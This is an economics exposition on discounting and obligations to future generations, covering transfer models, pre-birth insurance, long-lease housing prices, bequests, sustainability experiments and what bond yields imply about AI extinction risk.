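Suppose an official in this economy considers a project that costs 100 in period 2 and returns 150 in period 3. Without a transfer, she rejects it, because 100 would grow to 165 at the market rate. With either transfer, she approves it, because 100 would grow to less than 140. The three columns have the same technology and tastes and differ only in how property is divided.

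Each column is efficient, meaning nobody in it could gain without someone else losing. Howarth and Norgaard quote Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal's remark that an efficient outcome can still be "perfectly ghastly". In the first column, the second generation is far worse off than the first, yet an analyst who took her discount rate from that column would find nothing to correct. She cannot use the interest rate to judge whether the division of property is fair, because the rate depends on that division.

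The same is true over a longer period. Norgaard describes a version with trees instead of a resource that runs out, in which each of twenty successive generations cares to some extent about the next. If people give the next generation's welfare half the weight of their own, consumption falls by about four fifths over the twenty generations. Consumption holds steady at three quarters and grows at equal weight, and all three paths are efficient.

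Howarth and Norgaard tested what happens if there is no transfer and the public agency that sells the resource holds stocks back to help the worse-off second generation. The first generation's welfare falls from 4.94 to 4.54, and the second's rises only from 2.19 to 2.63, because it still has little capital to use with the extra resource. In another version, a transfer of 0.71 raises the second generation to 3.80 and leaves the first at 4.47, only slightly lower than when stocks are held back. Howarth and Norgaard therefore do not conclude that governments should simply use a lower discount rate.

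This supports Caplin and Leahy's view that transfers help later people more than low-return projects do. But Howarth and Norgaard add that if nobody will make the transfers, holding the resource back may be the best policy left, even though it is inefficient. Goodwill alone may not produce the transfers. In one version, living people care as much about strangers' children as about their own. As in the isolation paradox, nobody gives anything, yet everyone would be happier with a compulsory transfer, here of 1.07.

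The effect of property ownership on interest rates depends on technology. In Howarth and Norgaard's economy, the return on capital falls as capital accumulates. In Broome's forest the return does not fall, so giving later people some of the trees would leave the long-run interest rate unchanged.

### Insurance before birth

Even people who will inherit a fair share of the world's wealth cannot insure it before they are born. Gordon and Varian (1985), in *Intergenerational Risk Sharing*, explain why no company can insure it for them. Suppose an agent invests in a risky venture on behalf of people who will be born in fifty years. If the venture fails, they can refuse to cover the loss, since they never agreed to the investment. The agent therefore has no reason to hand over the profit if it succeeds. A government can avoid this problem if it can commit later taxpayers to covering losses.

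To see what insurance could achieve, suppose each generation saves 100 and then gains or loses 20 by chance. If each passes half of its own gain or loss to the next, it is left with the other half plus half of its predecessor's. These cancel out half the time, and the variance (the average squared deviation from 100) falls by half. If a hundred generations shared every gain and loss equally, the typical deviation would fall from 20 to 2. Gordon and Varian think such sharing may help justify paying for wars and recessions with debt that later taxpayers gradually repay.

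Sharing risk with later generations helps less when savings earn a return, because a loss passed on to them reduces investment and so grows over time. If savings double between generations, sharing with all later generations removes only a quarter of the variance, according to Gordon and Varian's formula.

In Ball and Mankiw's imaginary market, where everyone can insure before history begins, even a small loss has permanent effects. If savings double and the old unexpectedly lose 10, they and every later generation each end up about 5 poorer. Gains are shared in the same way.

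This insurance would change prices today. In the earlier example, one generation's savings of 100 will grow to 250 or 150, with equal probability. Without insurance, its members would value one unit of goods after a bad return as much as 1.67 units after a good one. If they could buy insurance from later generations, that figure would fall to 1.29. They would also have less need for safe investments. Without insurance, they would put some money into a safe asset that turned 100 into 187.5, but with insurance they would require about 194. Including unborn people in the market therefore raises the safe interest rate in this example, whereas many writers on discounting expect it to lower rates.

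Whether such insurance makes everyone better off depends on when one judges it. Gordon and Varian judge it when the policy begins, before anyone knows which generations will be lucky. The economist Dan Peled judges each generation's prospects at birth, when it knows what it owes. By that standard, the market outcome is efficient without the insurance, because a generation born just after a disaster would rather not help pay for it. Judging at the earlier date means treating people as having had an interest in a bargain before they existed. Peled's standard avoids this, but it leaves out a bargain that everyone would have accepted in advance.

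When some people are born too late to buy insurance, prices can also change merely because people expect them to. In *Do Sunspots Matter?* (1983), David Cass and Karl Shell used "sunspots" to mean events that have no effect on anyone's tastes, skills or harvests, but that people may believe will affect prices. Suppose there are 100 units of food whether or not sunspots appear. Because people act on their beliefs, Ann gets 60 units and Ben 40 if there are sunspots, and the reverse if there are none. Both would prefer to be sure of getting 50. If both can trade before they know whether there are sunspots, they will insure each other, and the sunspots will not affect how much they eat. If Ben is born afterwards, he cannot trade insurance with Ann, and the sunspots may determine how much each of them eats. Birth dates therefore matter in this model, although they made no difference in Shell's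 earlier one, where nothing was uncertain.

In *Displacement Risk and Asset Returns* (2012), Nicolae Gârleanu, Leonid Kogan and Stavros Panageas found a more lasting effect on share prices. New inventions can take business from existing firms and workers, and some of the profits will go to innovators who have not yet entered the economy. Investors cannot buy a stake in those profits today, as Chen (2026) explains in *Hedging the Singularity*, which applies the idea to AI shares. They can only buy shares in existing firms that are likely to do well when the inventions arrive, so these growth shares cost more and earn lower returns on average.

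Suppose a major invention has a 50% chance of arriving. People alive today will have 100 to spend without it and 80 with it, while newcomers will have 20 without it and 60 with it. A growth share pays 10 if the invention arrives and 5 if it does not. An ordinary share pays 5 if it arrives and 10 if it does not. With the patient saver's tastes, investors will pay about 8% more for the growth share, because it pays most when they are poorer. If the newcomers could trade before birth, both groups would share the gains from the invention and be richer when it arrived, so the growth share would sell for about 5% less than the ordinary one.

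The 8% premium comes entirely from what living people expect to lose. It would be the same if the invention gave the newcomers 600 instead of 60 but still left living people with 80. The newcomers' absence affects the price, but nobody could tell from the price how well the newcomers will live.

### What the repairs assume about who will exist

Absence alone therefore matters less than it seems. When there is no uncertainty and everything has an owner, letting all generations trade together changes neither prices nor property. Absence matters more for harms like the leak, where later people want something that no one can resell to them. Giving later people property shifts wealth to them, and it also changes interest rates unless technology fixes the return on saving. Insurance before birth changes the price of risk, and so the prices of shares and safe assets, even if each generation starts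 with the same property as before.

Giving unborn people property requires less of them than insuring them does. A government can reserve a forest for whoever is alive in 2150 without knowing who they will be, and if nobody is alive then, the reservation has no effect. Insurance works only if later people exist to pay when earlier ones are unlucky. In Ball and Mankiw's imaginary market, every trader even knows when he will be born.

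None of these models covers a choice that determines whether someone is born. Suppose the traders must choose between two policies, and Dan will exist under only one of them. He could offer part of his later earnings in return for that policy, but he will have those earnings only if the others choose it. If they choose the other policy, Dan will never exist, so there will be nobody who is deprived of his life. Before counting his offer, the traders must decide whether never being born would be a loss to him, and they cannot determine that from market prices.

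## What leases, bequests and experiments show about concern for later generations

The argument that market figures leave out unborn people assumes, as its fourth premise, that the living care too little about later generations and have too little at stake in their welfare. Economists have tested parts of this premise by studying what buyers pay for homes, what parents give their children, and what players in experiments leave for strangers.

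### Homes sold for a century and homes sold for ever

In England and Wales, a buyer can own a flat permanently (freehold) or for a fixed term (leasehold), commonly 99, 125 or 999 years. A leaseholder pays nearly the whole cost at the start and can let or sell the flat, but it returns to the freeholder when the lease ends. Singapore has a similar system, in which the state is the main freeholder. If a flat with 100 years left on its lease costs less than an identical freehold, the difference is what buyers will pay today to own the flat from year 100 onwards.

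Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2014) measured this difference in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, using almost 1.4 million sales of flats in England and Wales between 2004 and 2013.

| Years left on the lease | Price compared with a freehold |
|---|---|
| 80–99 | about 16% lower |
| 100–124 | about 10% lower |
| 125–149 | about 8% lower |
| 150–300 | about 3% lower |
| 700 or more | about the same |

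They also studied about 380,000 private sales in Singapore. Homes with 96 to 100 years left on their leases sold for about 12% less than freeholds, while those with more than 800 years left sold for the same price.

To turn a price gap into a discount rate, suppose that rents grow at a yearly rate g and buyers discount them at a yearly rate r. The share of a freehold's value that comes from rents after year T is then

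e^(−(r − g) × T)

If a 100-year lease sells for 15% less than a freehold, buyers' discount rate is about 1.9 percentage points higher than the growth rate of rents. Rents grew by at most 0.7% a year after inflation, so the discount rate is at most about 2.6%. Giglio and colleagues conclude that buyers discount rents more than a century away at a rate below this. The figure depends on the price gap used, and a 10% gap would raise it to about 3%.

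Both figures are far below the average return on housing, which they put at 6.5% a year or more. If buyers discounted all future rents at 6.5%, a 100-year lease would sell for only 0.3% less than a freehold. Buyers seem to apply a much lower discount rate to rents a century away than to rents in the next few decades.

The difference matters for public decisions. Climate damage of $100 occurring a century from now counts for about $2 today at the 4% rate that Nordhaus used in one version of his climate model, but for nearly $8 at 2.6%. In the earlier example of compensation for the leak in year 150, a 2.6% rate would lead the company to choose the sound store once it expected more than about 4,700 victims, compared with 151,000 at 5%.

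### Checks and a failed check

Flats on short leases might be worse flats, so Giglio and colleagues compared flats sold in the same month and postcode area, and allowed for size, age, condition, heating, parking and the number of bedrooms and bathrooms. They also looked at about 29,000 flats advertised for rent in London. Tenants care about a flat's quality but not about who will own it in a hundred years, so any hidden difference in quality should affect the rent. Rents did not vary systematically with the length of the lease. Buyers also do not seem to dislike leases as such, because they paid as much for a 700-year lease as for permanent ownership.

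In *Climate Change and Long-Run Discount Rates* (2015), Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues treat 2.6% as an upper limit on the discount rate for spending on climate change, because property is a risky investment, while measures that limit climate damage may work more like insurance. The limit does not hold if the measures bring the largest benefits when the economy is booming. Some economists expect this because a richer economy emits more carbon.

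Other studies also find that discount rates are lower for more distant payoffs, though they differ on how far rates fall. *The Time Value of Housing* (Bracke, 2017) used English lease sales from before 1993, when leaseholders gained a general right to extend. At 100 years, the discount rate was about 3% above rent growth, which would make a 100-year lease only 5% cheaper than a freehold. A National University of Singapore team studied condominium sales from 1995 to 2015 and found that rates fell to lower levels than earlier studies had estimated.

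Silva and Szumilo (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *Rates of discount past*, the first outside attempt to repeat the British study. Using public records for the same places and years, they found the same basic link between shorter leases and lower prices. But the link vanished when they allowed for the lease's original length, or when they compared flats within the same building. In the original study, allowing for original length had only reduced the price gap for leases with 80 to 99 years left from 16% to 13%.

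The effect of the years left on a lease is hard to separate from the effect of its original length. Giglio and colleagues had noted that among flats with 125 to 150 years left, only 3% had original leases longer than 150 years. Flats in the same building also often have similar leases, which leaves less to compare. The failed check may mean that buyers do not value distant rents, or only that the data are inadequate to tell whether they do. The price gap is well established, but the discount rate economists infer from it is now much less secure.

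One way around the problem is to compare the same flat before and after its owner buys more years on the lease. *Dynamics of the long term housing yield* does this for over 130,000 British lease extensions between 2000 and 2024, and estimates long-term returns from the rise in each flat's value, which removes most differences between buildings. But most owners extend when the lease is getting short. In the cases Giglio and colleagues could identify, about 84% of extensions were for leases with less than 80 years left, so the added years often begin within the lifetime of a child born today.

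### Why a childless buyer pays for the next century

Even if the 2.6% is right, we cannot infer from it whether buyers care about later occupants of their flats. Suppose a freehold flat costs £300,000, rents do not grow, and everyone discounts them at 1.9%. The same flat on a 100-year lease then costs about £45,000 less. Ann has no children and plans to sell in twenty years. The lease will then have 80 years left, making the flat worth about £66,000 less than the freehold. At 1.9%, the extra £45,000 for the freehold would grow to about £66,000 over those twenty years, so she is willing to pay it purely for the resale value.

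Ben wants to leave the flat to his daughter, who will leave it to her own children. He will pay the same £45,000 for their sake, so nobody can tell from the price whether the buyer was Ann or Ben. The gap is therefore consistent with both capitalisation and Barro's account of families who plan for every later generation.

Giglio and colleagues used a survey of about 200,000 owner-occupiers in England to check whether freehold and leasehold homes attract different buyers. Weekly incomes differed by £8 at most, and other characteristics were also similar. They take this as evidence against the idea that freehold buyers more strongly wish to leave bequests. But a survey of incomes and homes cannot measure how much either group cares about later generations, and because owners can resell, both groups have the same reason to pay for distant years.

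Some buyers may not have thought much about those years. When Giglio and colleagues informally asked buyers, valuers and estate agents how large the gaps were, the answers varied widely, with several valuers guessing too low and several buyers too high. When valuers had no sales to go on, they often used a standard discounting formula, so some prices may reflect that practice.

The leases are still good evidence against one version of the fourth premise. If the original estimates hold, owners have money at stake in what happens after their deaths and do not treat rents in the next century as worthless. That supports Stroup and Goodman's view that resale makes people look beyond their own lives. But, as with land near the waste store, the owners' financial stake depends only on what later residents will pay for a home.

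### A thousand dollars moved from child to parent

Gifts within families are more direct evidence of concern, because a parent cannot resell what she has given to her child. If parents who give to their children are altruistic in Barro's sense, they should adjust their gifts to offset exactly any money shifted between them and their children.

Suppose Ann has $100,000 and her daughter has $40,000. Ann gives her $10,000 because she thinks $90,000 and $50,000 is the best division. If $1,000 of income then moves from the daughter to Ann, the family's total is unchanged, so Ann should still want the same division. To restore it, she should raise her gift by the full $1,000, to $11,000. This prediction applies only to parents who are already giving.

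Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff (1997), in *Parental Altruism and Inter Vivos Transfers*, tested this with the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running American survey that keeps following children after they leave home. Inter vivos transfers are gifts people make while alive. Among parents who were giving money to a child, moving a dollar of income from the child to the parents raised the gift by less than 13 cents. In the example, Ann would give less than $130 more instead of $1,000. Altonji and colleagues concluded that the findings "strongly reject" the altruism hypothesis.

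The results reject the exact model, but parents may still love their children. Ann may not know that her daughter's income has fallen, or may worry that making up every loss would discourage her from working. She may also be giving partly in return for visits and help. But Barro's result about government debt requires gifts to adjust by the full dollar. The estimate also suggests how quickly concern might fade along a family line. If the daughter lost $1,000 and Ann gained nothing, Ann's gift should rise by less than $130. If every generation passed on losses at that rate, a loss of $1 million five generations from now would draw less than $40 from people alive today. This is only an illustration, because the survey covers gifts between two living generations, not sacrifices for people born in 150 years.

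### Money left at death

McGarry (1999) points to growing evidence that parents make large transfers to their adult children, both in life and at death. Parents tend to leave equal shares, although a parent who aimed to help most where the need is greatest would leave more to a poorer child than to a richer one. They could make up for this by giving the poorer child far more while they are alive, but the 13-cent estimate suggests that these gifts respond only weakly to income.

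Bequests can be unintended. People don't know how long they will live or whether they will need years of nursing care, so careful people keep money for both, and if they die early, their heirs receive what is left. Michael Hurd (1987), in *Savings of the Elderly and Desired Bequests*, reasoned that retirees who want to leave money to their children should spend their savings more slowly than retirees without children. He found that retired American parents spent theirs at least as fast as retirees without children.

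Later work gives intention a larger role. In *To Leave or Not to Leave*, Wojciech Kopczuk and Joseph Lupton (2007) estimated that older single Americans would leave about four fifths of their wealth at death, and that about half of this was because they wanted to leave something. In *Incidental Bequests and the Choice to Self-Insure Late-Life Risks*, Lee Lockwood (2018) examined why so few retired Americans buy annuities or insurance for nursing care. People who cared only about their own spending should want both. Retirees' choices make more sense if they also value leaving money, because savings they don't end up needing are then not wasted. In his model, bequests are a luxury, so rich people are willing to give up a much larger share of their wealth to leave them than poor people are.

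Intended and accidental bequests both add to the next generation's wealth, and both can lower interest rates by adding to savings. But an accidental bequest is money the giver saved in case she lived a long time, and it would be no larger if her great-grandchildren were going to be ill. Even an intended bequest depends on her wealth, and most wills leave money to people the giver has met.

### Five players and a shared pool

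In experiments, researchers can remove resale and family ties and see what people will give up for strangers who come later. Hauser, Rand and colleagues reported such an experiment in *Cooperating with the future* (2014). They recruited Americans online and put them into groups of five, each group standing for a generation. The first group had a pool of 100 units, and each player could take up to 20. If the group took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, every later group got nothing. After each generation there was an 80% chance that another would follow.

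Players kept what they took, so a selfish player would take 20 units. If every group took 50, the groups together would receive 250 on average, compared with 100 if the first group emptied the pool.

When players chose for themselves, 68% took no more than a fair share of 10 units. Yet of the 18 pools whose games went on to a second generation, only four survived the first. Two were left for the third generation, and none for the fourth. A few greedy players were enough to ruin a group. If each of five players has a 68% chance of taking no more than a fair share, the chance that all five will do so is about 15%.

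In another version, each player proposed an amount, and everyone had to take the median, the middle proposal of the five. All 20 pools then survived until their games ended. Only three of the five players now had to be willing to share, and with the same 68% chance for each player, that happens about 81% of the time. Voting also raised the share of players who proposed 10 units or fewer to 88%, which makes the chance of a willing majority about 99%. Hauser and colleagues suggest that some players will leave something for the future only if they are confident that others in their group will too, as in Sen's assurance problem.

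Pools survived much less often when the vote bound only three of the five players. Those three voted among themselves, and the other two could take what they liked. Hauser and colleagues simulated longer games by drawing at random from the players' choices. After fifteen generations, 84% of the simulated pools survived when the vote bound everyone and 1.5% when it bound only three players.

The experiment supports Marglin's claim that private choices can understate what living people want for later generations. Two thirds of the players gave up at least half of what they could have taken, but someone who saw only the empty pools might conclude that most players did not care about the next group. However, a vote can only reveal concern that voters already have. A majority of selfish voters would have emptied every pool, and later groups had no vote.

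Hauser and colleagues also report that, among 128 countries, the more democratic ones tend to have more sustainable energy policies, after allowing for income, education and corruption. This is weaker evidence, because countries differ in many ways besides how democratic they are, and such policies also benefit people now alive.

### Replications and newer games

The main result has held up. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists a successful repeat from 2018 in its entry *Cooperating with the future*. *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* (Lohse and Waichman, 2020) reports a laboratory version of the game with 420 German students. Each player in a group of three had €10, and the group had to give up €15 in total for the next group to receive anything. As before, 68% of players gave a fair share or more, and most groups failed. Of 17 sessions,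 five reached the second generation, two the third and none the fourth.

In 18 other sessions, players could pay €1 to take €3 from a selfish member of their own group. Ten of those sessions reached the second generation, five the third and three the fourth. Punishment helped, but it cost so much that players' average earnings were not significantly higher. This result is relevant to problems like climate change, where no world government can enforce a vote. In another new version, by Hauser, Balmford and Marino, players did not know exactly how much they could safely take, and voting still helped to protect the pool.

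In experiments, people's generosity toward later players depends on who those players are. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* describes two experiments with over 3,000 people, one using arbitrary groups and the other Japanese and Chinese nationality. People were more likely to choose the sustainable option when later members of their own group would benefit, and more likely to choose the selfish option when outsiders would benefit instead. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) gave some players a 50% chance of being in the next generation themselves. These players left more for that generation, except when the researchers played the sound of a crowd talking.

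*Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* describes an earlier experiment in which groups of three also made more sustainable choices when one member had to speak for later generations. This somewhat resembles Broome's trust, but the spokesperson could only argue and could not bid for anything.

All these games make it unusually easy to be generous. In the original version, a player could earn a bonus of at most $1, so taking only a fair share cost her about 50 cents. She knew exactly what would harm the next group and how to prevent it. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that real later generations will be our relatives, will probably be richer and may have better technology, and any of these could change how much people are willing to give up. The recipients in the games are also people who are already alive. In *Neural mechanisms underlying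 interindividual differences in intergenerational sustainable behavior*, which used a game based on the original, the "next generation" was four people who would take part about a week later.

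## What market prices can say about extinction risk from AI

Nobody knows how likely advanced AI is to kill everyone, whereas players in the pool experiments knew exactly what would ruin the next group. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Some economists look to bond prices for another estimate, because investors lose money when they misjudge the future.

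Interest rates can depend on the chance of extinction, but not on how many later lives extinction would prevent. The price of fire insurance on a house, by contrast, depends on both the chance of a fire and the value of the house.

### How a yearly hazard raises the interest rate

Let h be the hazard rate, here the probability that humanity dies out in the coming year if it has not done so already. A dollar saved today does some good next year only if humanity survives, which has a probability of 1 − h. The saver's condition therefore becomes

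u′(c₀) = (1 + r) × b × (1 − h) × u′(c₁)

If she consumes the same amount in both years, the two u′ terms cancel, which leaves

1 + r = 1 / (b × (1 − h))

When h is small, this raises the interest rate by about h, so the hazard becomes another term in the Ramsey rule. If the rate would be 2% without any extinction risk, a hazard of 1% a year raises it to 1.02/0.99 − 1, or about 3%. Over thirty years, a yearly hazard of 1% adds up to a 26% chance of extinction.

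Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, find the same effect in all the main kinds of model economists use to explain interest rates. But other expectations can move the rate just as much. In the table, an extra dollar does the saver twice as much good if she has half as much to spend.

| What savers expect next year | Interest rate |
|---|---|
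| The same consumption as this year | 2% |
| A 1% chance of extinction | 3% |
| A 1% chance of such abundance that an extra dollar is worthless | 3% |
| A certain 1% rise in consumption | 3% |
| A 1% chance that consumption halves | 1% |
| A 1% chance of extinction and a 1% chance that consumption halves | 2% |

The interest rate falls when people fear becoming poorer, because they save as a precaution, and rises when they fear dying. If they fear that AI might either impoverish or kill them, the two effects can cancel out, leaving the rate the same as if they feared neither.

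These figures are also based on the assumption that people cannot change how much they consume in total. In Broome's forest, trees grow by 5% a year regardless of what people expect, so the interest rate stays at 5% and the owners respond to the danger by felling more trees. In Ramsey's analysis, people would save less, and the rate would rise only as capital became scarcer.

### Ten billion later lives or ten trillion

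Suppose two worlds each face a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and their living people have the same property and prospects. Extinction would prevent ten billion later lives in the first world and ten trillion in the second. The expected loss from one year of this risk is therefore 100 million later lives in the first world and 100 billion in the second. The interest rate is 3% in both, because the saver's condition includes the chance of extinction but not the number of later lives that extinction would prevent.

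Interest rates do not reflect how many later generations extinction would prevent, even if savers care deeply about those lives. A saver deciding whether to keep a dollar until next year needs to know how likely it is that anyone will be alive to use it and how much good it will do them. Keeping the dollar does not make humanity more likely to survive, so the number of later generations does not affect her choice. It could affect how much she would pay to reduce the risk of extinction, but the interest rate does not measure that.

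A greater danger of extinction also makes long-term investments in safety look worse, because it raises interest rates. Suppose that $100 million of research today would prevent $400 million of damage from AI accidents in fifty years. At a 2% interest rate, the benefit is worth about $149 million today, and an analyst would approve the research. If a 1% annual risk of extinction pushes the rate up to 3%, the benefit is worth only about $90 million, and she would reject it.

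For ordinary accidents, the lower figure is right, because there is about a 40% chance that nobody will be alive in fifty years to benefit. But if the research would also make extinction less likely, the analyst should add the value of the lives it may save, and she cannot infer that value from the interest rate.

### Claims that pay after the end

A contract that pays $1 million on the day after the last human dies would have a price of zero, whether the chance of extinction was 1% or 50%. Nobody would buy it, since neither the buyer nor her heirs could spend the money, and anyone could safely sell it for a cent. Andrews and Farboodi, in the July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, point out that this is an exception to the usual assumption in finance that a claim which might pay something must cost something.

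Someone who expects extinction can still bet on it by borrowing money to spend now, since she will have to repay it only if humanity survives. But she gains little by it. Suppose Ann has $100,000 to spend over two years, the interest rate is zero, and she has the tastes of the patient saver. If she comes to believe there is a 10% chance of extinction before the second year, her best plan is to spend about $52,600 in the first year instead of $50,000. The change is worth about as much to her as an extra $140.

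Because believers shift so little of their spending, a minority of them has only a modest effect on the market. If everyone agreed with Ann, the interest rate would rise from zero to about 11%. If people who agreed with her held a tenth of all wealth and everyone else expected no extinction, it would rise to only about 1%.

Markets are also worse at correcting mistakes about extinction than mistakes about companies. An investor who correctly bets that a company will fail can collect her winnings when it does, but one who correctly expects extinction and bets that interest rates will rise profits only if other investors come to share her fear while there is still time to spend the money.

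In *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (2006), Robert Barro tried to explain why shares have returned so much more than safe government bonds. Wars and depressions can explain some of the gap if shares lose more of their value than bonds do in such disasters. Barro also considered the end of the world, which cannot explain the gap because it would make both shares and bonds worthless.

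Suppose a share and a bond each pay $5 a year forever and sell for $100 at an interest rate of 5%. If a 1% yearly risk of human extinction raises the rate to about 6%, both prices fall to a little over $80. Buyers of either then earn about 6% a year for as long as humanity lasts, so comparing their returns would not reveal the danger.

### What low interest rates imply about AI

Chow and his co-authors began the debate about AI and interest rates in January 2023 with a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They considered two outcomes of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. AI could kill everyone, or it could speed up economic growth to 30% a year or more. Either prospect would raise interest rates, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be dead or very rich. With η equal to 1 and pure time preference of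 1% a year, growth of 30% gives an interest rate of 31%.

Actual rates were far lower. Chow and colleagues reported that the American government's thirty-year rate, after inflation, averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021, Britain had sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%. The researchers concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within thirty to fifty years or investors were badly wrong. They estimated that if investors were wrong, at least $1 trillion could be made in the market for American government bonds alone.

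To test whether expected growth raises interest rates, they used inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts from 89 countries. When forecasters raised their estimate of a country's growth by one percentage point, its interest rate after inflation typically rose by 0.2 to 1 point, with an average of about half a point. The link was clear, but changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in interest rates.

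They had no comparable test for extinction, because nobody has measured how that risk has changed over time. Instead, they cited studies of people who learned how long they were likely to live. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people who could expect to live longer saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But someone who expects to die young can still save for her family, whereas extinction would leave nobody to inherit.

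Interest rates have stayed low as AI has advanced. British inflation-linked government bonds still yielded only about 2% in June 2026. That March, one of the three economists discussed why the growth that Silicon Valley expects was not yet showing up in interest rates, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

Rates this low are hard to reconcile with a very high extinction risk, but a smaller risk could easily go unnoticed in them. A 10% chance of extinction over thirty years, the same figure as the median in the survey of researchers, is about 0.35% a year and would raise interest rates by about a third of a percentage point if nothing else changed. Raising η from 1.25 to 1.5 in Freeman and Groom's formula for the British discount rate has about the same effect, and nobody can measure η that precisely.

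This comparison leaves out the chance that AI makes people rich. Investors who expected AI to arrive soon and either kill everyone or bring growth of 30% a year should demand interest rates far more than a third of a point higher. Low interest rates are therefore stronger evidence that investors do not expect transformative AI soon than that they think it would be safe.

Even that evidence is weaker if growth does not reduce the value of future money. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* quotes an objection from Nicholas Decker, who argues that growth brings better goods as well as more of them. Someone who expects AI to produce a treatment for ageing in ten years may save more now to afford it. Interest rates could also stay the same if people care only about their wealth relative to others, because growth that enriches everyone would not make anyone feel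 richer.

Chow and colleagues accept that either possibility could cancel the effect of growth, but neither would cancel the effect of extinction risk, because there is no reason to save for a future good if nobody will be alive to enjoy it. The link between interest rates and extinction risk is therefore better supported in theory than the link with growth, although there is much less evidence for it.

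According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version of the work also considers uncertainty about future consumption, which can lower interest rates. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* reports that the 2026 work still finds that AI has a large effect on interest rates, but an unclear effect on the extra return that shares pay over safe bonds.

Few bonds last longer than fifty years, so their prices are little help in judging later dangers. The prices of long home leases could in principle cover a longer period. If buyers came to expect a 1% yearly risk of extinction and raised their discount rate by one percentage point, a 15% price gap between a 100-year lease and a freehold would shrink to about 5.5%. The main British lease study ends in 2013, too early to show any recent concern about AI. A smaller gap today could also mean that buyers had become less patient.

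### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

The nearest historical parallel is the Cold War, when many people feared a nuclear war that might kill most of humanity. The economist Joel Slemrod compared private saving in the United States with opinion polls about nuclear war and with the Doomsday Clock, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' estimate of how close the world is to catastrophe. Americans tended to save less when the danger seemed greater. In *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990), he found that among 19 rich countries in the 1980s, saving was also lower where people were more afraid of nuclear war.

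Slemrod and the political scientist Bruce Russett also examined a 1990 survey of 431 Americans. Their article, *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1993), linked a lower expectation of war to higher saving. This fits the theory better than a comparison of countries does, because people in the same country face the same interest rates and similar taxes.

Chow and colleagues think these studies are severely limited as evidence about extinction. People who expect a war may differ from others in age, income or outlook, any of which could affect how much they save. A nuclear war would also probably leave survivors, who would be poor and glad of any savings that remained. Fear of such a war could therefore raise some people's saving and lower others', while fear of certain death could only lower it. None of the studies shows that the fall in saving was large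 enough to move interest rates.

Other researchers have looked at share prices during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Richard Burdekin and Pierre Siklos (2022) studied daily prices in the United States, Canada and Mexico, and concluded that investors saw very little risk that nuclear weapons would be used. David Finer (2021) found that shares fell further in companies whose headquarters were more exposed to the missiles in Cuba.

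Finer's method works for a war that would destroy some companies and spare others. Investors who feared a strike on one city could sell shares in companies there and buy shares elsewhere, which would lower some prices relative to others. Investors who feared extinction could not make this trade, because no company would survive.

### Bond yields after new AI models

Interest rates depend on so many things that we can infer little about any single fear from their level. Andrews and Farboodi therefore looked at how bond yields changed when companies released new AI models. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns by holding it until it is repaid. If a release changes what investors expect from AI, yields should move around that date.

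A September 2025 study examined 15 AI model releases from 2023 and 2024 and found that yields on most American government bonds typically fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point. An extended version, out by July 2026, covered 30 releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. It also found that long-term yields fell, and that they stayed lower for about six weeks.

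To test whether this was a coincidence, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After allowing for the number of bonds tested, they found that chance alone would produce changes as strong as those within fifteen trading days of a release about 4% of the time, and as strong as those within thirty trading days 13% of the time.

They also divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Its users moved their forecast for the arrival of general AI earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around those 17 releases. The theory predicts the opposite if faster progress makes investors expect more growth or more danger.

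In a simple version of Andrews and Farboodi's model, the average release led investors to lower their estimate of either yearly growth, by 0.049 percentage points (if η is 2), or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, by 0.098 percentage points. An extreme outcome can be extinction ("doom") or limitless abundance ("bliss"). They show that we cannot tell from bond prices which of the two investors expect, because an extra dollar is worthless in both.

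The second figure adds up to 2.93 percentage points over all 30 releases. For the yearly probability of doom or bliss to fall that far, it must have started at 2.93% or more, which implies a chance of at least 59% over thirty years. Yet thirty-year American rates averaged only 0.7% in 2022. Investors who thought doom or bliss that likely would have accepted such a low rate only if they also expected to become poorer if neither happened, or were saving heavily as a precaution. A growing belief that AI is safe is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

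Andrews and Farboodi found a more direct way to test this. Suppose an ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond, both due in 2045, sell for $60 and $80. If investors come to see a 10% chance of extinction before 2045, the prices fall to $54 and $72. Both fall by a tenth, so the ordinary bond still costs three quarters as much as the inflation-linked one. A change in this ratio must come from beliefs about what will happen if people survive, such as how high inflation will be.

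Around the AI releases, long-term ordinary bonds rose in price relative to inflation-linked ones. The shift was only marginally significant for bonds with nine years to run, but was stronger for longer ones. A change in the chance of doom or bliss cannot account for all of this, and investors may have expected AI to keep inflation lower.

Several economists have proposed explanations that involve no change in extinction risk. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether investors were lowering their forecasts of growth. They suggest that good news about AI makes the American government's finances look stronger, so investors accept a lower yield on its debt. Andrews and Farboodi reply that the price of insurance against an American default should then have fallen, and they found no clear sign that it did. AI could also enrich people who already save much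 of their income, and they would then buy more bonds.

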